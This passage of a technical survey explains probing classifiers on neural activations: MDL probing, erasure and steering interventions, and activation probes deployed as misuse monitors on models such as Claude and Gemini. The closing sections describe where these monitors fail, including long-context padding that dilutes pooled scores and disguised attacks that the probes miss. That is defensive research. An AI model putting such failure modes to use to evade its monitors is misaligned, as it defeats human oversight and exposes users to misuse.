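Accuracy doesn't measure how much effort a probe needed to reach it. To measure this effort, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. They measure the effort by the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

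A label to which both sides assign probability p costs −log₂ p bits. In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block contains t₁ labels and costs log₂ K bits for each, where K is the number of classes, because nobody has a trained probe yet. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. The total is

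L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

This example uses two invented properties, A and B, each with 16 labels and two classes. For simplicity, the probe gives the same probability to every correct label in a block.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Probability for A | Bits for A | Probability for B | Bits for B |
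|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 labels | 0.6 | 1.47 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 4 labels | 0.8 | 1.29 | 0.6 | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 8 labels | 0.9 | 1.22 | 0.9 | 1.22 |

The probes are equally good by the end, but the code for property A takes about 6.0 bits and the code for B about 8.2. Without a probe, either would take 16 bits. The code for A is shorter because the probe learns the pattern from fewer examples.

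Voita and Titov compared real part-of-speech tags with random ones on ELMo, using probes with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, which don't yet include context, the probes were more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Ranking the tasks by online code length, where shorter is better, gave the opposite and more sensible order, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, ranking by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight cases, while ranking by code length never did.

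The measure also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another of their experiments, probes for parts of speech scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the online code for the random version was 53% longer.

With cached activations, computing the code length takes only about as much compute as training one more probe. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time, so the training sets for all the intermediate probes add up to about the size of the full dataset. But a cue in the data, such as the word "bomb", would also give a very short code, so code length needs the same baselines as accuracy.

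### How strong a probe should be

Hewitt and Liang prefer probes that are accurate but selective, which usually means linear ones. Pimentel and colleagues, who want the most accurate probe available, object to the control task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table that stores the tag of every training word and assigns the most common tag to the rest. If 3% of the test words are new and the most common tag is right for 13% of them, the table scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.87 = 97.4%. Maximising selectivity thus favours probes that memorise words poorly, although remembering words is part of knowing a language.

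The two groups also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with a hidden layer often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plurals. They suspect that the probe combined separate signs of a name and of a plural to make a distinction that wasn't in the representation. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe is more accurate overall and therefore misleads less often.

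Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is clear. Someone who wants to know whether a layer contains any information about a label should use the strongest probe they can train. A linear probe's failure, for example, isn't enough to show that activations no longer reveal a patient's sex. The strongest probe is the one that does best on held-out data, which isn't necessarily the largest. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before GPT-OSS-20B wrote anything, whether the model would succeed at a task. With the model set to reason at length, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a multilayer probe 0.76, so the linear probe missed a good part of the signal. But when the probes predicted the success rate instead, the multilayer ones deteriorated more than the linear ones.

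A limited probe is better for finding out how easily information can be read, or for comparing layers. A layer's activations, taken together, normally retain everything in the sentence, so perfect probes would give every layer the same score and could not show which layers are easier to read.

Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe can't extract some information about dependencies, and that a researcher might choose a probe with a hidden layer to extract it. The online code is a reasonable compromise because it allows a large probe but counts the examples the probe needs. The choice between random labels and altered representations as a control matters less. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two are equivalent as long as the control is random.

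It's easy to train a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer on the same cached activations. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for small models trained on formal tasks. On the second layer of one transformer, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the probe with a hidden layer 0.969, which is close enough that the choice between them hardly matters.

### Reading the checks together

The scores below are invented accuracies for a probe that decides whether a word is used literally or figuratively. The two uses are equally common in the data, so chance is 50%. The test sentences are new but contain words from the training set. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about one point, so a difference of a point or two means little. The verdicts concern what information can be read from the layer. Testing whether the model uses that information requires experiments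 that change the activations.

| Case | Probe | Random label for each word | Untrained copy | Text classifier | Probe on a new source of text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 58 | 66 | 68 | 88 | Training made the property easy to read, and the probe works on other texts. |
| B | 91 | 90 | 85 | 89 | 70 | Remembering words could explain the score. Put different words in the training and test sets, and try a smaller probe. |
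| C | 91 | 58 | 67 | 90 | 62 | A cue in the text probably gives the label away. Rebuild the data with matched pairs. |
| D | 91 | 58 | 90 | 68 | 87 | The property is easy to read, but there is no evidence that training made it so. |
| E | 91 | 58 | 66 | 68 | 60 | The probe relies on something peculiar to the first dataset, unless only its threshold is off. |
| F | 55 | 51 | 53 | 54 | 54 | There is no good evidence of a linear signal. If a multilayer probe scores 88, and 56 on random labels, the information is present in another form. |

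## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can pass every check on data and capacity and still detect information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer of width 2 produces h = (h₁, h₂), and the next layer has a weight of 0 for h₂. A probe might read a label from h₂ with perfect accuracy, even though changing h₂ would not affect the output.

### Properties the task never needed

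Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether this happens in trained networks. They trained networks to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. They trained other networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Then they froze all the networks and trained probes to tell past from present in new sentences. The probes had one hidden layer, and no verb appeared in both their training and test sets.

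| How the network builds a sentence vector | Probe accuracy, trained on mixed tenses | Probe accuracy, trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Average over a recurrent network's states | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| The same, with word vectors that start out random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Chance accuracy is 50%. Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which were pretrained on general text. But the last row shows that a network can keep some of this information even without pretrained vectors.

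In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c did not affect the answer, yet probes detected it well above chance, and more accurately in wider networks. Training does not reward a network for discarding irrelevant input, so a network with spare capacity may keep it.

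### Removing a direction

One way to test for use is to delete the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If w is a binary probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, this projection removes everything the probe reads:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Take h = (1, 2) and w = (0.6, 0.8).

- Score before: h·w = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2.
- Part of h along w: 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76).
- Result: h′ = (−0.32, 0.24).
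- Score after: −0.192 + 0.192 = 0.

Every activation now scores 0, so this probe can no longer separate the classes, but a new probe might. For example, if the class averages differ by (2, 1), the projection removes (1.2, 1.6) of that difference and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains another probe on the projected activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

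Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP on BERT's last layer in five steps:

1. Collect the activations for 100,000 words labelled with a grammatical property.
2. Remove the property with INLP.
3. Feed the changed activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with the same number of random directions removed, to see how much damage any removal of that size does.
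5. Add the true labels back as an extra input and retrain the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, untouched | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
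| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not make the model worse at predicting words. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09.

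The result for dependencies is much less informative, because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal on that scale also ruined the predictions. Coarse parts of speech are the clearest positive case. In the runs above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal cut it only to 54.6%. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. That fits a model that uses part of speech, because knowing the hidden word's part of speech narrows the choice to a few words for determiners but only to thousands for nouns.

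### Erasing in one step

*LEACE* (2023) replaces INLP's loop with a formula. It uses a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, when the loss is convex, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by its class average. If those averages are all equal, the classifier would then receive the same input every time and could only make a constant guess.

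With two classes it is therefore enough to remove δ, the difference between the class averages. In the example above, one projection along (2, 1) would have done it. This method is called mean projection. LEACE also makes the averages equal, but does so with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For two classes, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁺(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁺δ]

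where μ is the overall average, Σ the covariance matrix of all activations and Σ⁺ its inverse (or pseudoinverse). LEACE measures how far h lies towards one class with the direction that LDA uses, then moves h along δ.

In the earlier LDA example, the two entries have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. If the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), mean projection turns (2, 1) into (0, 1). LEACE turns the same vector into (0.9, 1), because it keeps the part of the first entry that the second entry predicts.

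*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that AUROC can still detect a linear signal when two classes have equal average scores. If one class always scores 0 and the other scores −1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise, both average 0, but treating lower scores as evidence for the second class gives an AUROC of 0.75.

The choice of eraser changes the conclusions. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal did more harm than INLP in two of three cases, so INLP gave no evidence of use in those two. Random removal did not do more harm than mean projection or LEACE in any of the three. The finding that erasing phrase boundaries did no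 damage looks safer, since an eraser that removes too much should exaggerate the damage.

*LEACE* also erased part of speech from every layer of several language models, fitting each layer's eraser after applying the earlier ones. The prediction loss of LLaMA 30B rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.62. This is good evidence that the model depends on the erased directions, but some of the damage may come from something other than losing part of speech. The loss of Pythia 12B rose to 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits from guessing based on token frequencies alone.

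### Pushing along a direction

The other intervention, known as steering, adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αw

With α = −5, the activation (1, 2) from the first example becomes (−2, −2), and the probe's score falls from 2.2 to −2.8. The score always changes by exactly α, so the model uses what the probe finds only if its output also changes in the way we would expect from the label.

Any large enough push will disrupt a model, so steering experiments need a random-direction control too. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) draws random directions and scales them to the length of the real push. At that model's width of 2,048, the cosine between a random direction and w is typically about 0.02, so the control hardly moves the activation along w. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) adds a control with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

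*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a positive result with such controls. It fitted a direction for answer correctness on 200 questions, scaled it to 5% of the average activation length, and used it to steer Qwen2-7B on 617 other questions. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points and a direction at right angles to the learned one by −0.3, neither statistically significant. The learned direction had an advantage of at least 4 points in all six models tested.

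### The Othello board

The best-known case that combines probes with interventions is the Othello network from the first section. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer of width 512 to predict legal next moves from the list of earlier ones. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves and included neither the board nor the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

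Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did little better on this network than on an untrained one, while probes with a hidden layer were nearly perfect, so they concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the probe linear but labelled the occupied squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

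| Probe | Labels | Lowest error in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained network | Black, white, empty | 26.7% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The first three rows come from Li and colleagues and the last from Nanda and colleagues, who give slightly different figures for black and white (25.0% for linear probes and 1.3% for nonlinear ones).

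To test whether the network uses this board, both studies changed one square in the activations and checked whether the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board. Nanda and colleagues added the linear probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for that square to the activation. If the altered board has N legal moves, the error count is the number of illegal moves among the network's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them.

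| Change to one square | Method | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | Gradient descent | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square on a board that legal play can't reach | Gradient descent | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Adding the linear direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Adding the linear direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each row is an average over 1,000 test positions. The baseline is no edit, and a random push of the same size would have been a useful second baseline. Still, a random push is very unlikely to produce almost exactly the legal moves of one particular altered board. The result for unreachable boards is especially convincing, because the network can't have memorised moves for positions that never occur.

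Li and colleagues had to edit several layers. When they changed a disc in only one layer, the next layer largely restored the original disc, probably from information the edit hadn't touched. A failed edit to a single layer is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores what the probe finds.

The gradient edits worked even though the network's representation of the board turned out to be linear under better labels. So an intervention can show that a network uses information without showing that the researcher has correctly described how that information is encoded.

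The board only partly explains the network's moves. From about move 30, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Adding the linear directions still worked in these late positions, cutting average errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms operate side by side. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. This shows that the representation is common but doesn't add evidence that models use it.

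### Removal can damage other features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that a probe's direction usually contains more than the property it was trained to predict. They consider activations with one entry for a person's profession and one for gender. They prove that, even if the gender entry alone predicts gender perfectly, a maximum-margin linear probe for gender will also use the profession entry whenever profession separates the examples closest to the boundary, because using both entries widens the margin.

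The earlier projection example shows the consequence. Suppose the first entry of each activation represents profession, the second represents gender, and the gender probe is w = (0.6, 0.8). Two people with the same profession and different genders have activations (1, 2) and (1, −1). Projecting out w gives (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.12, −0.84). A classifier that uses only the sign of the profession entry gives both people the same output before the projection and different outputs after it. Its accuracy may therefore drop, and under amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier had been using gender.

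The fifth step of amnesic probing addresses part of this problem. When Elazar and colleagues added back the true coarse parts of speech, word prediction recovered fully, to 97.3%. With dependency labels, it recovered only to 73.8%, so removing the dependency information had also removed other information.

LEACE and mean projection help in a different way, by removing far fewer dimensions. But they can't separate two properties that are correlated in the data, because they remove everything that covaries with the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes an eraser called SPLINCE that preserves the activations' covariance with the main task's label, but not with every other correlated feature. The safest conclusion from a successful erasure is that the model uses the property or something linearly correlated with it.

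Even if erasing a property doesn't change the model's output, the model might still use that property, because these methods leave nonlinear traces from which later layers may rebuild it. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Erasing the property at every layer makes this recovery much harder.

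### A push can open an unused path

Steering can also work through a part of the network that normally does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. The idea fits in a network with three hidden entries:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first entry has no connection to the output and the second is always 0, so the output depends only on the third. For x = 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For x = 5, the activation is (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

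A probe along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 also predicts x perfectly, because the first entry contains x. When x = 1, replacing the activation's component along v with its value for x = 5 adds 2 to each of the first two entries. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, as if the input had been 5. The probe and intervention results agree, but in normal use no information about x reaches the output along v.

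Something similar can happen in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to pick the right name to complete a sentence. Patching one direction inside a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the layer's entire activation did not reduce it (the measured reduction was −8%).

A useful check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again. In the toy network this leaves only the second entry, which is 0 for every input, so the patch no longer has any effect. Limiting the size of the patch isn't enough. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a patch can activate a dormant path even when it is no larger than natural differences between activations.

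Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. That's reasonable if the aim is to control a model, because an unusual route can still lead to the desired output. But the effects don't show that the model ordinarily uses the direction.

### The best probe is often a poor push

A good classifying direction cancels noise, which a good steering direction doesn't need to do. In the two-entry example with correlation 0.9, LDA's direction is (1, −0.9). Pushing an activation along it also lowers the second entry, although the classes don't differ in that entry.

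*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested a whole range of directions between LDA's and the difference of means by varying the shrinkage λ:

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ

Σ_W is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. To compare the directions fairly, the researchers set the strength of each push so that every push changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

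In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction was 27–56% more effective for steering than the difference of means itself, though this advantage shrank or vanished when the study used matching texts for probing and steering.

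A probe's direction can separate two classes perfectly and still be much less effective for steering than another direction. On Llama-3.1-70B, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* found a linear probe that separated two kinds of reasoning step with an AUROC of 1.000. When the model was steered to suppress tool use, average tool use was 1.235 with the probe's direction, 0.235 with the difference of means, and 1.680 with a random direction. Testing only the probe's direction would have seriously underestimated how much this information can affect the model.

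A better choice of direction doesn't always solve the problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven methods to make a model answer more questions correctly, including the probe's direction, the difference of means and three trained adapters. None helped consistently, although the evaluations were small. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a linear direction in Gemma showed whether a gain or loss in a gambling task had been realised, even on new kinds of prompt, but steering along it didn't reliably change the model's risk choices. That paper proposes requiring causal control for claims about mechanisms.

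Requiring control is too strict if "control" means a successful push along one direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors that a probe could detect in medical language models. Adding a fixed direction didn't correct the errors, but erasing the information with LEACE lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, and the damage was specific to that direction. The models therefore seem to have depended on those directions, even though a constant push along them didn't improve performance.

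Steering may also change a behaviour other than the one the researcher wants to fix. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where they had given wrong answers inconsistently when asked repeatedly, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had consistently repeated a wrong answer. When repeated sampling had shown that a model could give the right answer, steering rarely made it do so.

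## Running probes as monitors on deployed language models

When a company uses a probe to detect misuse, the probe only has to pick out the right conversations, at a cost the company can afford for all of its traffic. The company doesn't need to know whether the model itself uses the information the probe reads.

### Cost per token

A language model computes its activations anyway while it answers, so the only extra work is the probe's own. For a binary linear probe on one layer, that is d multiplications and about d additions per token. On Llama-3.1-405B the numbers are:

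- Probe: 2 × 16,384 ≈ 33,000 operations per token.
- Forward pass: 2 × 405 billion = 810 billion operations per token.

The probe therefore adds about one part in 25 million to the main model's compute. A separate 8-billion-parameter language model reading the same tokens would add 16 billion operations per token, or 2%, nearly 500,000 times as much as the probe. Companies have used classifiers that are even larger relative to the main model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that its first system for blocking jailbreaks added 23.7% to compute.

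A probe that reads many layers still needs far less computation than a separate classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count 377,000 operations per token for a probe on 46 layers of width 4,096, against 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

These counts leave out the work of copying activations out of the model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured this on Qwen2.5-7B. Capturing one layer added no measurable delay when the model processed one text at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it processed eight at once. The captured activations took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. These measurements don't include the probe's own arithmetic.

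### Detecting high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested how a monitor that uses so little compute compares with language models doing the same job. Its probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. The six test sets came from other sources and included medical records, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, so the probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with its labels.

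The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model detected 55%. A company may not be able to tolerate more false alarms than that, so AUROC makes both monitors look better than they would be in deployment.

Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the probe significantly, because the synthetic data didn't fully cover that setting. With more of these examples, the probe outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted as a classifier.

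Some of the probe's errors came from single words. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency". Harmless text could also lower the score of a harmful request, as when a question about harassing people followed a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona.

### Pooling scores over long inputs

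The second kind of error gets worse as inputs get longer. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on a Claude 3 model to detect requests for help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. A probe on the average activation did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which uses 0.6% as much compute as the main model.

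They then kept the same probe but scored every token and computed a moving average of the scores:

EMAₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × EMAₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and the score for the whole text is the highest value of the average. This change alone made the probe better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, though not as good as one that used 9%. A third version appended a question about whether the text was harmful and read the last token of the question. It did about as well as the moving average, but the main model has to process the extra tokens.

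Another option is the learned weighting of tokens by Kantamneni and colleagues, known as an attention probe. With q as the vector that sets the weights and v as the one that gives the scores, the formula is:

score = Σ exp(q·hₜ)(v·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hₜ)

In deployment, this requires only two running sums, one for the numerator and one for the denominator. A softmax probe is similar but computes its weights from the scores themselves. In the high-stakes study, these two methods and the plain mean were the best of six pooling methods, and using only the last token did consistently poorly.

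To see how the methods differ, suppose a probe scores harmless tokens −2 and harmful tokens +6, and the alarm goes off if the pooled score is above 0. The harmful tokens are consecutive. The attention probe gives any token that scores +6 a weight 100 times as large as the others.

| Pooling | 10 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 10 harmful tokens in 1 million | One stray +6 in a harmless text of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
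| Mean | −1.92 | −2.00 | −1.99 |
| Attention | 2.02 | −1.99 | −1.27 |
| Highest token | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Highest moving average | 5.99 | 5.99 | 2 |
| Highest average over 10 tokens in a row | 6 | 6 | −1.2 |

The attention probe works on the short text but fails on the long one, because a million small weights add up to more than ten large ones. Using the highest token score catches both attacks but also raises a false alarm. Only averaging over short windows classifies all three texts correctly.

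*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found the same pattern in a real system. Researchers at Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones. They made the long prompts by surrounding a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

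All the probes in the table below read a single layer. The attention, MultiMax and rolling attention probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, so they are not linear. MultiMax scores every token with several learned vectors, then adds up the highest score from each vector. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average.

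| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
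| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A company that cared more about missed attacks might prefer a different probe.

Training on long prompts solves the problem directly, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations for so many tokens don't fit into the processors' memory. The rolling attention probe performed nearly as well without any long training examples. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs so far, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best had an error of 2.53%, not significantly different from that of rolling attention.

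The choice of pooling mattered far more than the random starting point. Training each design from 100 starting points and keeping the one that did best on validation data typically lowered the test error by only 0.3 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst designs in that comparison was more than ten times as large.

### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

The Gemini probes check only what the user sends. A probe that monitors replies has to output a score at every token to determine whether to stop the model, but its training labels apply to whole conversations. A harmful and a harmless conversation may share an opening, and ordinary training pushes the probe's estimated probability of harm towards 50% on that opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

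In their 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the loss. They average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, then minimise

Σ wₜ × loss(y, z̄ₜ), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

Suppose the averaged scores at three points in a harmful conversation are −4, −4 and 3. The cross-entropy losses are 4.02, 4.02 and 0.05, so an unweighted average would be 2.69, almost all of it from the harmless opening. Weights of 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.998 reduce the loss to 0.06. If the conversation were harmless, the score of 3 would have a loss of 3.05 at nearly full weight. Training therefore adds little penalty for low scores early in a harmful conversation but a large one for a confident false alarm, which suits a monitor that can cut off a reply because of a single alarm.

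Researchers tested a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get around Claude's safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than probes on fewer layers. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

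### Cascades with a larger classifier

A cascade uses the probe to decide which conversations a more expensive classifier should examine. If a fraction f of traffic goes to the second stage, the cost is

cost of probe + f × cost of second classifier

If the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses a quarter as much compute as the main model, the total overhead is about 1.4%. The probe can then have a fairly high false-alarm rate, because its false alarms use extra compute instead of interrupting users.

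The studies differ in which conversations they pass from the probe to a second classifier. Anthropic's system passes on those with the highest scores, then combines both classifiers' scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe. The Gemini system accepts the probe's verdict above an upper threshold and below a lower one, and uses a language model for scores in between. The high-stakes study passes on the conversations with scores closest to the median and averages the two results. That rule makes sense for its test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes, but in real traffic the median conversation is probably harmless, so the rule would pass on the wrong ones.

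On Gemini, combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much, although the error bars were wide. In the high-stakes study, running a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as running it on every case.

The most detailed evidence from real traffic comes from the 2026 Anthropic system. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of it. Testers tried to get detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from each version. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it works on more than five of eight target questions.

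| System | Compute (first version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a language model | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

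The probe saves a great deal of compute. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated.

The gain in security is less certain. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the last system. If vulnerabilities were as common as in the cascade without a probe, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time, so the difference could be due to chance. The last two systems also protected different Claude models, which makes them harder to compare.

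Companies now use such probes in their products. Google DeepMind researchers write that their work informed the probes now running on user-facing versions of Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag possible cyber misuse in real time. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 consist of a probe that checks all traffic and a language-model classifier that checks flagged conversations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) cites the Opus 5 system card as an example of monitoring activations for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. These deployments do not establish that probes are reliable under adversarial pressure.

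### Setting the alarm threshold

An operator first has to decide what counts as one case. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, may give the probe many chances to raise an alarm within one task. As with the many tokens of a long text, each chance adds to the risk of a false alarm. Ten chances with an independent 5% risk each give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The operator should therefore take the highest score from each harmless task and use those scores to set the threshold.

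Gao uses a standard statistical rule that sets the threshold at the r-th highest score among m independent harmless cases. If future cases come from the same distribution, the true false-alarm rate at that threshold follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, or lies below it when scores are tied. The operator picks the largest r for which the rate is below the budget with 95% confidence.

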